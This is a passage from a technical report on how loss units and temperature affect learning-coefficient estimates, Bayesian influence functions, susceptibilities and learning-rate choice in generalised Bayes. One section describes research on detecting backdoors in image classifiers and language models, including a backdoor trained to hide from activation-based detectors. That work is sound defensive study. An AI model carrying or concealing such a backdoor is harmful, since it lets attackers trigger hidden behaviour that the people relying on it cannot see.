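Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so an estimator based on the variance needs no baseline. When the volume law is an exact power, the excess loss follows the gamma distribution derived earlier. Its variance is λ/(nβ)², which gives

λ̂ = (nβ)² · ( variance of the sampled loss )

Imai (2019) introduced this estimator in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (another name for learning coefficients). Watanabe had already cancelled the baseline by sampling at two temperatures and comparing the average losses. Imai let the gap between the temperatures shrink to zero, which turns the comparison into a derivative. The variance appears because it determines how fast the average loss falls as the inverse temperature rises. Imai proved that the estimate converges to λ as the dataset grows if β is a constant divided by log n and the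 usual assumptions of singular learning theory hold.

Imai tested the estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions with λ = 0.75, simulating 1,000 datasets of each size. With 1,000 data points per dataset, the estimates averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.139. Watanabe's method with a narrow temperature gap averaged 0.798, but its standard deviation was 0.887. With a gap ten times wider, Watanabe's method did about as well as Imai's but required a second sampling run.

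Larger models are harder because a variance takes more samples to measure than an average does. With λ = 100 and 100 independent draws from the gamma distribution, the standard deviation is 1 for the mean-loss estimate and about 14 for the variance estimate. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* also reports that Imai's estimates varied widely in preliminary experiments. Its method uses a baseline loss again, but computes it from posterior samples at β = 1 instead of from w*. It averages the probabilities that the sampled models give to each observation and takes the negative logarithm of that average. This lowered both bias and variance in tests on normal and Poisson models. The method requires a loss that is a negative log-probability, and the tests did not include neural networks.

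Imai's estimator also assumes the program computes the loss on all the data. Neural-network samplers usually record batch losses, which vary even when the weights don't change. If the loss has variance s² across examples, batches of m examples add (nβ)²s²/m to the estimate. With the ResNet18 settings, this is about 104 for s = 0.1 and about 10,400 for s = 1. This error grows with the square of the loss scale, so a comparison between two losses could mostly reflect how much each one varies from example to example. The same noise largely averages out in the mean-loss estimate.

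### Subtracting the batch noise

Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), published in June 2026, measures this noise and subtracts it:

1. Run SGLD from the checkpoint, having decided in advance which steps to keep.
2. At each kept step, hold the weights still and compute the loss on N fresh batches.
3. Record the mean of those N losses and their variance s². Since the weights didn't move, s² contains only batch noise.
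4. Compute the variance of the means across steps. This mixes real changes in the loss with the noise remaining in each mean.
5. Average s²/N over the kept steps, which estimates the remaining noise, and subtract it.
6. Multiply the result by (nβ)².

The evaluation batches must be independent of the batches and random noise that move the chain. Cai proves that the result is then correct on average for the path the chain took, even if the noise level changes along the path and the chain hasn't converged. The subtraction is standard in the analysis of variance. It can produce a negative number by chance, and replacing negative results with zero would bias the average upwards.

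Cai first tested SIVE on w² and a²b², which both have λ = ½. Cai added a hidden constant to each loss and noise with standard deviation 0.002 to each evaluation. With nβ = 10,000 and N = 64, the noise should add 6.25 to the raw variance estimate.

| Estimator | w² | a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-loss, with the true minimum as baseline | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean-loss, with the lowest loss on the path | 11.0 | 11.0 |
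| Raw variance | 6.83 | 6.68 |
| SIVE | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The SIVE results are close to the values the variance estimator should return without evaluation noise. Cai calculates these as 0.554 for w² at this step size and 0.425 for a²b² with perfect sampling. The chains used exact gradients, so this comparison tests only the correction for evaluation noise.

On the five MNIST networks, the correction changed the shape of the curve:

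| Epoch | Raw variance estimate | Share due to batch noise | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw estimate falls in every network, whereas SIVE rises. In each network, SIVE falls by 86–88%, reaches its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rises by 28–39%. Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four spring widths. Both the early drop and the late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

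These noise shares remained after Cai averaged over 512 batches of 64 images at each step, or 32,768 evaluations. With one batch per step, the noise at epoch 40 would have added about 318,000 to an estimate of 180. On MNIST, it would be simpler to evaluate all 60,000 training images, which would remove the evaluation noise completely and take less than twice as much computation. SIVE is more useful for datasets too large to evaluate in full at each step.

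### What the correction leaves in place

SIVE corrects only the measurement of the loss. It doesn't correct errors from finite steps, short chains or noisy gradients, and the result still depends on nβ and γ. At epoch 40, the average ranged from 65 with the narrowest spring width to 840 with the widest. Cai also made the spring width proportional to the typical size of a checkpoint's weights, so γ changes as the network trains.

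It does not remove the slope either. At epoch 1, the checkpoint-baseline estimate is −3,161 and SIVE is +1,385, the opposite signs that a sloping loss produces. To see how much the slope mattered later, Cai subtracted g·u, the change in loss predicted from the slope at the checkpoint, from each sampled loss. The late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. At the main spring width, SIVE rose by 48 between epochs 40 and 100 because the covariance term rose by 280, which outweighed falls of 167 in the variance of the slope part and 65 in the variance of the remainder. Cai treats the rise as a reproducible feature of this measurement at a stated spring width, not as evidence that the learning coefficient or the curvature increased.

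### Measuring against the network's own predictions

Ji and colleagues avoid the slope by using a different loss, the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of this loss, with a baseline of zero, so a mean-loss estimate computed from it can't be negative. In the one-weight example at w = 0.105, the estimate becomes about ½ instead of −12. Batch noise also shrinks, because the KL has zero slope at the checkpoint for each individual input.

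This also makes some comparisons between losses cleaner. Cross-entropy and the Brier score were guaranteed to have equal λ only when the model predicted the true probabilities and none of those was zero. We can instead replace cross-entropy with the KL to the checkpoint's predictions, and the Brier score with the squared distance from the checkpoint's predicted probabilities. A softmax output layer, which language models and most classifiers use, never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so on a finite set of inputs the comparison rule gives both replacements the same λ at every checkpoint, whatever the true probabilities are. Their finite estimates can still differ greatly.

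The drawback is that the KL-based estimate no longer depends on the correct answers, so shuffling all the labels in the dataset would leave it unchanged. A small weight change that corrects a wrong prediction raises the loss, just as one that spoils a correct prediction does. Even a network with random, untrained weights has a well-defined λ under this loss, which describes how tightly the network's arbitrary predictions constrain its weights. Watanabe's link between λ and Bayesian learning concerns the fit to data, so it doesn't apply to such a checkpoint. A change in the KL-based curve during training can show that the predictions constrain the weights more or less tightly than before, but not that the network has moved to a more or less degenerate minimum of the training loss.

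## Do Bayesian influence and susceptibilities have the same problem?

Bayesian influence functions and susceptibilities are covariances over samples from the localised posterior, so they depend on the curvature cut-off γ/nβ just as LLC estimates do. The units of the loss also enter a second time, since a covariance multiplies two measured quantities. Covariances are easier to measure in other ways, because they need no baseline loss and a program can record an example's exact loss at every step. However, noisy batch gradients still affect where the samples lie. The calculations and toy examples in this section are original to this report unless otherwise cited.

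### Influence near a minimum

In a quadratic basin, the samples follow a normal distribution centred on w* with covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the average loss and I is the identity matrix. Let g_i be the gradient at w* of one training example's loss, and g_φ the gradient of the other measured quantity φ. A small displacement u changes the two quantities by about g_i·u and g_φ·u, which gives

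BIF ≈ −g_iᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ g_φ

Kreer and colleagues derive this for β = 1 and compare it with the classical influence function, which calculates how far the minimum moves when one example gets slightly more weight. The shift is −g_iᵀ(nH)⁻¹g_φ, but the inverse doesn't exist if some directions have zero curvature. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every curvature. At β = 1, the localisation strength γ equals this constant.

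At other temperatures, it helps to rewrite the formula as

BIF ≈ −(1/nβ) · g_iᵀ (H + (γ/nβ)I)⁻¹ g_φ

The damping on the average loss is therefore the curvature cut-off, and the BIF is 1/β times the damped classical influence. In one experiment, Kreer and colleagues use nβ = 200 with 47,500 training images. A raw covariance there would be about 240 times the damped classical influence, because the sampler weights the average loss as if there were only 200 images.

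If γ is far above nβh in every direction, the formula reduces to −g_i·g_φ/γ, which depends on the similarity between the two gradients but not on the curvature. Kreer and colleagues use this gradient similarity, which they call GradSim, as a simple baseline.

Now multiply every loss by c. Both gradients and every curvature grow by c, so the contribution of a direction with curvature h is multiplied by

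c² · (nβh + γ) / (c·nβh + γ)

For c above 1, this factor is close to c in directions where the loss dominates and close to c² where the spring dominates. If φ isn't a loss and keeps its own units, the factor lies between 1 and c. The total can change by a factor outside these ranges, because contributions from different directions can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The table uses the earlier model with curvatures 10 and 0.1, nβ = 30 and γ = 100. The query example's loss has gradient 1 in the sharp direction and 0.4 in the flat one. A negative BIF means more weight on the training example would lower the query's loss.

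| Training example's gradient (sharp, flat) | BIF | BIF, losses × 10 | Correlation | Correlation, losses × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.0025 | −0.032 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| (0, 0.4) | −0.0016 | −0.123 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| (1, −0.4) | −0.0009 | +0.091 | 0.23 | −0.58 |

A change of units makes the first two examples swap places and turns the third from helpful to harmful.

The first-order term vanishes when the network fits the training example exactly, because g_i is then zero. The next term, which Kreer and colleagues also derive, depends on how sharply the two losses curve. It grows by a factor between 1 and c², so the effect of units also depends on how well the network fits its data.

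### What correlations remove

Kreer and colleagues also use a normalised BIF, which divides each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. The result is the negative of the Pearson correlation. They introduced it because examples with highly variable losses can dominate raw covariances.

Multiplying an example's recorded loss by a constant doesn't change its correlations. But the sampler also uses the loss, and multiplying it by a constant there moves the cut-off, so rankings and signs can still change, as the last two columns of the table show.

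Correlations can also reflect the sampler's warm-up. A chain starts at w*, near a minimum, so most losses rise together at first. Suppose two losses have unrelated fluctuations with the same standard deviation, and both rise steadily over the run by about 3.5 times that amount. Their correlation will be about 0.5, even though the examples are unrelated. Discarding a burn-in reduces this effect, but several of the studies below don't discard one.

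The number of draws also matters. With 400 independent draws, two unrelated losses typically have a correlation of about 0.05 in either direction by chance. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, which makes the error larger. Averaging over many pairs of examples may not help much, because all the pairs use the same draws.

For language models, the user also has to choose between losses on tokens and losses on whole sequences. Kreer and colleagues tried averaging the token losses in each sequence before comparing sequences, and also comparing every pair of tokens and then averaging the covariances. Both methods gave the same benchmark scores. Raw covariances have to match in this way, because the covariance of two averages equals the average of the pairwise covariances, so the result doesn't show that influence is robust to the choice of loss.

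Averaging token correlations can give a different sign from correlating the summed loss with the query. Suppose a sequence has one token whose loss has standard deviation 10 and correlation −0.2 with the query, and another whose loss has standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. The average correlation is +0.3, but the summed loss has a negative covariance with the query because the first token's loss varies much more.

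A separate problem is whether the sampler's loss is summed or averaged over tokens. The algorithm Kreer and colleagues print sums the loss over the tokens in a sequence, but their fine-tuning experiment averages the losses it records. If the sampler used the sum, their nβ of 800 for sequences of 1,024 tokens would be equivalent to an nβ of about 818,000 with an averaged loss.

### Predicting what retraining will do

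Kreer and colleagues tested influence by retraining networks on random subsets of the data. To predict the loss on a test example, they added up the influences of the training examples in each subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over the retrained networks. Multiplying every influence by the same positive constant doesn't change the LDS.

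Their main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on CIFAR-10. They retrained it 100 times, used all 10,000 test images as queries and repeated the experiment five times. They mainly compared the BIF with EK-FAC, which approximates the classical influence function by breaking the Hessian into blocks. The BIF scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when they attributed to fewer training images and slightly lower, within the margin of error, when they attributed to more. Both scored higher than GradSim and TRAK, which uses compressed gradients.

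Scores varied substantially between repeats. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss part of the effect of training examples.

The comparison also varies the damping. EK-FAC ran with a damping of 10⁻⁸, whereas the BIF settings correspond to an effective damping of 50. The two programs may scale the Hessian differently, but these values differ by a factor of five billion. Both methods estimate the same formula to first order, so the BIF's advantage on small datasets could come from the difference in damping. Kreer and colleagues are tempted to attribute the advantage to the BIF's sensitivity to higher-order effects, but say they can't rule out approximation errors or something more mundane.

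Kreer and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly. They left EK-FAC at its default settings because these worked well, but searched over settings for the BIF. On CIFAR-10 they computed the LDS for 40 combinations of nβ, γ and burn-in. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the scores were stable for every combination where the sampled losses settled, so careful tuning probably doesn't explain the BIF's good result on CIFAR-10. The sweep didn't include comparable changes to EK-FAC's damping.

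The BIF did much worse on the language-model test. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. The BIF scored 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim. Its score was the best from a wide search, and choosing the highest of many noisy scores on the same benchmark tends to exaggerate performance, so the BIF lost despite an advantage in tuning.

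The BIF should approach GradSim as the spring gets stronger, so its worse performance is surprising. With good sampling, suitable settings and the same weights, it should do at least about as well as GradSim. One possible reason for the gap is that Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights move in their language-model experiments. Warm-up, too few draws and the sampler's preconditioner could also contribute. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to close it.

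On ImageNet photographs, the two methods often gave similar training images the most influence, but they sometimes disagreed about the sign of that influence. For a photograph of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the BIF and harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the BIF was working at a coarser resolution, at which any fruit helps the network recognise fruit. The third example in the table shows that a different cut-off can reverse a sign, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the disagreement doesn't confirm this explanation.

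### Influence that changes during training

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tracks influence across checkpoints. It predicts that influence can change sign and reach sharp peaks when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. The argument treats the posterior as a mixture of two groups of weights, one for each stage. If a fraction π of the samples belongs to the first group, the difference between the groups adds

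π(1 − π) · (difference in mean loss on i) · (difference in mean loss on j)

to the covariance of two examples' losses. This term is largest when the samples divide equally between the groups.

The first test used a small linear network that learns the features of eight objects. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. At first, the dog example helps the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. The same example hinders learning about the sparrow while the network learns to tell mammals from birds.

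The sampler settings were chosen by matching the BIF curves to the results of retraining without one object, so the close agreement between them is partly due to tuning. But the retraining curves also show the sign changes, as does a separate mathematical derivation, so the sampler didn't create them. In another test, removing the dog for only 100 training epochs affected the cat most around the time that measured influence peaked.

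These results don't show that the samples moved between two groups of weights. Gradient similarity alone produces the same pattern. In this network, the similarity between the gradients of two different objects is proportional to

(r_i · r_j) · (h_i · h_j)

where r is an object's vector of prediction errors and h its vector of hidden activations. Early on, the dog and the sparrow have similar errors because the network hasn't learned what animals have in common. Once it has, the remaining errors mostly concern mammals and birds and point in opposite directions. The hidden activations are still similar, so the product becomes negative. It is most negative around the time the network starts to learn the new distinction, and it shrinks as the errors disappear. The match with retraining was generally best when the spring was strong, and the temperature mattered less, which fits this explanation.

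For Pythia-14M, the study measured correlations between tokens with different roles. Influence between induction tokens, which repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, began to change after about 128 training steps and peaked around step 30,000. Influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign. The study tried two values each of nβ and γ and chose the combination that best predicted a token's role from its most influential neighbours. It reports similar overall dynamics for all four combinations, whose cut-offs differ by up to a factor of eight.

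Using the same settings at every checkpoint doesn't guarantee a consistent measurement, because the landscape changes. If every curvature in the toy model rises tenfold while the gradients stay the same, the correlations change exactly as in the last two columns of the table, including the sign change. A sign change in a real curve could therefore mean that examples now help or harm each other differently, or that the landscape has become sharper relative to the cut-off.

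The chains were also short, at 200 steps with no burn-in. Plain SGLD at those settings would reach less than a fifth of the final variance in the flattest directions. The study used a preconditioner that can lengthen the steps considerably, but how much it lengthens them depends on the gradients, which also change during training.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained another Pythia-14M from scratch, saved it every 100 steps and measured losses on random token sequences whose second half repeated the first. Correlations between repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply as the model formed induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern. Correlations involving unrepeated parts stayed low. All these correlations came from the same chains, which sampled weights using ordinary text, so a shared change in sampling is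 unlikely to explain the difference.

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from an intervention on a transformer with three million weights. The researchers multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during different 500-step windows. Doing this in the earliest windows delayed or disrupted the formation of induction heads. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference, and starting later sped up their formation. The BIF between induction tokens in an unmodified run predicted this pattern, falling fastest during the windows where the intervention sped up formation. They measured the intervention's outcome from attention heads, without using the sampler.

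### Groups of examples and anomalies

The full table of correlations can also show which examples a network processes in similar ways. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use covariances of this kind in their loss kernel. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that they showed the method separates examples that rely on different circuits in a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Adam and colleagues also introduced maps of examples that treat one minus the correlation as a distance. These maps depend on which examples lie near each other, so multiplying the recorded losses doesn't affect them, but moving the cut-off can.

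Keenan and colleagues use correlations to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and activates with a trigger. They measure how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on a set of trusted examples. Since the correct answer for the new input is unknown, they use the network's own answer as the label. A low correlation suggests the network is processing the input abnormally.

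They chose correlation over covariance because anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses. They also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two losses differ in mean or variance. Scaling all recorded losses by the same factor doesn't change this coefficient, but scaling only one example's loss does.

Keenan and colleagues tested the concordance version on 25 combinations of image dataset and attack, using the same sampler settings for all of them. Its average defence score was 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing method. In language models, the area under the detection curve, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.98 for every backdoor they tested, including one in a model trained to hide it from detectors that inspect internal activations.

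Their explanation is that a backdoor mainly uses flat directions, which hardly affect normal behaviour, so its gradients have little in common with those of trusted examples. Gradients in separate sets of Hessian directions do have zero covariance under the quadratic approximation, but this is true at every temperature, and even for pure Gaussian noise with no loss. The language-model settings also give a cut-off of 5,000, so the spring probably dominates in almost every direction. A comparison with plain gradient similarity would show how much the posterior sampling contributes.

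This application doesn't seem to need precise settings. Keenan and colleagues tried 63 combinations of γ and nβ, and every version of the detector worked well when γ was above 1,000, which is a wide range. They tested only one CIFAR-10 network and one type of backdoor.

### How susceptibilities work

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculate susceptibilities for each token as follows:

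1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, and consider the average loss L when only that component's weights move.
2. Choose a token in its context and measure how its own loss ℓ differs from L at each sampled set of weights.
3. Take minus the covariance between these two quantities. This gives the component's response to making that token slightly more common in the data.
4. Repeat this for every component to get a list of numbers for the token, called its susceptibility vector.

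The response to a larger category of data, such as computer code, is a weighted average over its tokens. According to Gordon and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the vectors for many tokens into a matrix, one token per row, and used a singular value decomposition to find its main patterns. In a transformer with three million weights, this method linked induction patterns in text to the circuit that continues them.

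Susceptibilities depend on units differently from influence. At a minimum, L has no slope, so the first-order term disappears. Suppose the average loss has curvature h in some direction of the component's weights and the token's loss has curvature h_t. With only those weights moving, the direction contributes

½ · h(h − h_t) / (nβh + γ)²

to the susceptibility. A token whose loss is more sharply curved than average makes this contribution negative. If all losses grow by c, the contribution stays almost the same where the loss dominates and grows by c² where the spring dominates.

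For example, in the two-direction model, one token's curvature might exceed the average by 10 in the sharp direction, and another's by 1 in the flat direction. Multiplying all losses by 10 then makes the first token's susceptibility 1.7 times larger and the second's 63 times larger. If the average loss has a slope in the component's weights, the susceptibility also includes an influence-like term that grows by a factor between c and c².

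Dividing all of a component's susceptibilities by their standard deviation removes any factor they share, but not changes like these, which differ from token to token.

### Do clusters survive a change of temperature?

Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibility vectors for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, using 32 components. They standardised each component's values and then subtracted each token's average across components. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group, which produced 510 clusters. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for text formatting fall in different clusters.

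Their theory describes language as a mixture of modes, the statistical patterns mentioned earlier, and explains each token's vector as a combination of the network's responses to them. How strongly a token expresses each mode depends only on the data, but the size of each response depends on nβ and γ. The network may therefore respond weakly to a mode it has learned if the relevant directions lie below the cut-off.

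To test whether the loss landscape matters, they repeated the analysis with nβ = 0. The loss then has no effect on the samples, which are just Gaussian noise around the trained weights.

| | nβ = 3 | nβ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Variance explained by the largest shared pattern | 71% | 87% |

Opening and closing quotation marks fell into separate clusters at nβ = 3 but not at nβ = 0. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the posterior samples contain information that noise alone doesn't.

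The difference is larger than the quadratic formula suggests. With γ = 300, the curvature cut-off at nβ = 3 is 100, so directions with much lower curvature should behave almost exactly as they do under pure noise. Either some important directions are very sharp, or the result depends on something outside the formula, such as higher-order terms or sampler errors. Repeating the analysis at several positive temperatures would show whether the 510 clusters depend on this setting.

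Some evidence for the clusters comes from outside the sampler. Gordon and colleagues compared them with features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts. About 51% of the clusters had a matching feature in the larger Pythia-70M. The researchers also recalculated the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The original clusters stayed much better separated than random groups, even though the researchers used nβ = 10 for the two largest models.

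### Comparing the settings

The table lists the settings for the main experiments. The last column gives the feature of the estimates on which each main claim depends.

| Experiment | nβ | γ | ε | Chains | Draws per chain | γ/nβ | Claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreer, ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 1,000 | 100 | Rank |
| Kreer, tokens in Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 8×10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | Rank |
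| Kreer, CIFAR-10 retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 100 | 50 | Rank |
| Kreer, Pythia-14M retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 2×10⁻⁶ | 4 | 300 | 63 | Rank |
| *Influence Dynamics*, Pythia-14M | 256 or 1,024 | 500 or 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 200 | 0.5–3.9 | Sign, timing |
| Keenan, images | 100 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,750 | 100 | Rank |
| Keenan, language models | 10 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Rank |
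| Gordon, Pythia-14M | 3 | 300 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 100 | 100 | Clusters |
| Gordon, Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 100 | 30 | Clusters |
| Hitchcock, lattice | 50 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 512 | 0.01 | Sign, trend |
| Hitchcock, particles | 1,385 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 16 | 200 | 0.0007 | Sign, trend |

Gordon and colleagues took 55 steps between draws for Pythia-14M and 160 for Pythia-1.4B, so their chains had many more steps than draws.

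Most of these claims don't depend on the absolute size of a covariance, so an unknown overall factor barely affects them. The exceptions are claims about the height of a peak in influence or the strength of a component's response to a pattern. Standardising within one checkpoint can't show whether either has grown between checkpoints. Claims about signs, ranks and clusters avoid that problem, but they still need checks at several values of γ/nβ. The existing checks range from 63 combinations for one backdoored network to a single comparison with pure noise for the token clusters.

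## How have Bayesian statisticians set the temperature for a loss?

Statisticians faced the problem of units before anyone estimated an LLC. In generalised Bayesian inference, they replace the likelihood with another loss and must then decide how much weight to give it relative to the prior. In Bayesian deep learning, researchers kept the likelihood but found that sampled networks often predict better at temperatures below 1. The worked examples in this section are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

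### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies a prior by the probability of the data under a model. Someone who only wants to estimate a median may have no believable model of the data, but can still write down a loss. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that the valid update is then

new density of θ ∝ exp( −η · total loss of θ on the data ) × prior density of θ

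This distribution minimises its KL divergence from the prior plus η times the expected total loss. The KL term follows from coherence, the requirement that updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once.

Coherence doesn't determine η, which statisticians call the learning rate (unrelated to the size of training steps). If the loss is the negative log-probability under a model, η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes. For other losses, multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the best θ, so the definition of θ doesn't determine the constant. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) therefore treats η as part of the user's preferences and asks users to state what property they want their choice of η to produce.

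The localised posterior has the same form. The term nβL is β times the total loss over n examples, so β is the learning rate. The spring term is a Gaussian prior centred on w*, which is unusual because w* normally comes from the same data.

Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set η without recommending one. For example, the user can decide how many observations the prior should count as, or choose η so that the expected loss from one observation matches the expected loss from the prior. For squared error with noise variance σ² and a Gaussian prior on a single mean, the second method gives η = 1/(2σ²), the same factor that turns squared error into a Gaussian likelihood.

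### Why the rules for choosing a rate disagree

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested four rules for choosing the learning rate, using models whose assumptions were wrong.

- **Expected information.** Holmes and Walker measure how far one observation moves the posterior from the prior. They choose η so that real data move it as far, on average, as an ordinary Bayesian update would if the model were correct.
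- **Bootstrap information.** Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017), reweight the observations at random, refit the parameter each time and match the information in the posterior to that of the refitted values. With one parameter and plenty of data, η is the curvature of the loss divided by the variance of its gradient across observations.
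- **Coverage.** Syring and Martin choose η so that a 95% credible region contains the best parameter in 95% of repeated datasets, which they approximate by resampling the data.
- **SafeBayes.** Grünwald's method scores each observation by its average log loss under the posterior from earlier observations, and chooses the η between 0 and 1 with the lowest total. It aims to stop the posterior of a wrong model from failing to settle on the best parameter.

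Suppose a model estimates a mean and assumes noise with standard deviation 1, when the true standard deviation is 2. With n observations and a very wide prior, the posterior variance is 1/(ηn), but the variance of the sample mean is 4/n, so correct coverage requires η = ¼. The bootstrap rule also gives ¼, because the loss has curvature 1 and gradient variance 4.

Holmes and Walker's rule sets η to √((1 + D)/(4 + D)), where D is the average squared distance between the prior's draws and the true mean. This is ½ for a prior concentrated at the truth and close to 1 for a wide one. SafeBayes gives η = 1 with a wide prior, because the posterior mean is then the same for every η and a larger η only narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss of a posterior draw. At η = 1, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Wu and Martin's simulations of this model fit this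 pattern. Coverage was good under the bootstrap and coverage rules, but it fell under SafeBayes and Holmes and Walker's rule as the assumed noise became more wrong.

The order changes in a regression with four coefficients, where the size of the noise depends on one input. The table gives Wu and Martin's averages over 1,000 simulated datasets in the most extreme version of this regression.

| Rule | Rate, n = 100 | Coverage | Rate, n = 400 | Coverage |
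|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Expected information | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap information | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The estimated coefficients were about equally accurate under all four rules, so the rate mainly affected the reported uncertainty.

No single rate is right for every direction in this example. The coefficient on the input that controls the noise needs a rate of roughly ¼, and the other three need about 1. In general, one rate can match the posterior's covariance to the sampling covariance only if the covariance of the gradients is proportional to the curvature matrix (*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, 2025). The bootstrap rule averages over directions, and its values at n = 100 are probably also high because gradient variances are hard to estimate from little data.

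A learning rate can't correct a posterior centred in the wrong place. Wu and Martin estimated the point on a medical scale beyond which patients report feeling better. With a badly wrong logistic model and 400 patients, every rule for choosing the learning rate gave coverage between 23% and 29%. They then dropped the model and used the share of misclassified patients as the loss. The coverage rule gave learning rates of 0.23 to 0.50 and coverage of 93–97%. SafeBayes gave learning rates of 0.95 to 0.99, close to its upper limit of 1, with coverage as low as 59%. That limit has a clear meaning for a log-likelihood, but for another loss its meaning depends on the loss's units.

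*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "correct coverage", covering a population quantile and producing an interval that contains a required share of the population. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) calibrates η for one chosen quantity at a time. It uses the fact that giving an observation slightly more weight changes a posterior mean at a rate of −η times a covariance. The BIF is the same expression without η, which explains the factor of 1/β noted earlier.

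### The cold-posterior effect

A negative log-likelihood should need no calibration, because the model fixes its scale and the correct temperature is 1. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reported that this didn't hold for neural networks.

They raised the whole posterior density to the power 1/temperature. For the localised posterior, this would divide both nβ and γ by the temperature, whereas a learning rate changes only nβ. A temperature of 1/10 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and dividing the prior's variance by ten.

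Wenzel and colleagues tested ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and a text network that labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They sampled with a variant of SGLD that has momentum. For the image network, they ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data, saved 27 networks and averaged their predictions. At temperature 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and cross-entropy both improved considerably at temperatures below 1/10, and the average still beat ordinary training at 1/10,000, where the 50,000 images count as 500 million. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

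Eight earlier papers had used cold posteriors or a related adjustment. In two of them, the temperature got into the code by accident.

### What could cause it?

Wenzel and colleagues augmented the CIFAR-10 data by randomly flipping and cropping the images during training. The network learns from many versions of each image, but each image still counts only once in the posterior. If the versions carry as much information as five separate images, a temperature of about 1/5 corrects the undercount. Heek and Kalchbrenner had already used this argument to justify a temperature of 1/5.

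**Curated labels.** Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) proposes that the usual likelihood doesn't account for how people build datasets. Suppose curators keep an image only if three independent labellers agree. If each chooses a label with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. Leaving aside the chance that an image is rejected, the correct log-likelihood is then three times the usual one, which is equivalent to a learning rate of 3.

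**Poor priors.** Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their Gaussian prior and found that a typical one assigned most images to the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect, which was stronger in larger networks.

**Inexact sampling.** Wenzel and colleagues found that cold posteriors did best at every batch size they tried, and estimated that more samples wouldn't make temperature 1 perform as well. They compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more exact method that can reject bad moves. The two samplers' results agreed closely, and both did best at temperature 1. But this test used tiny networks with ten units per hidden layer and artificial data drawn from the prior, so it provides little evidence about the sampler's accuracy on ResNet-20.

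### The full-batch evidence

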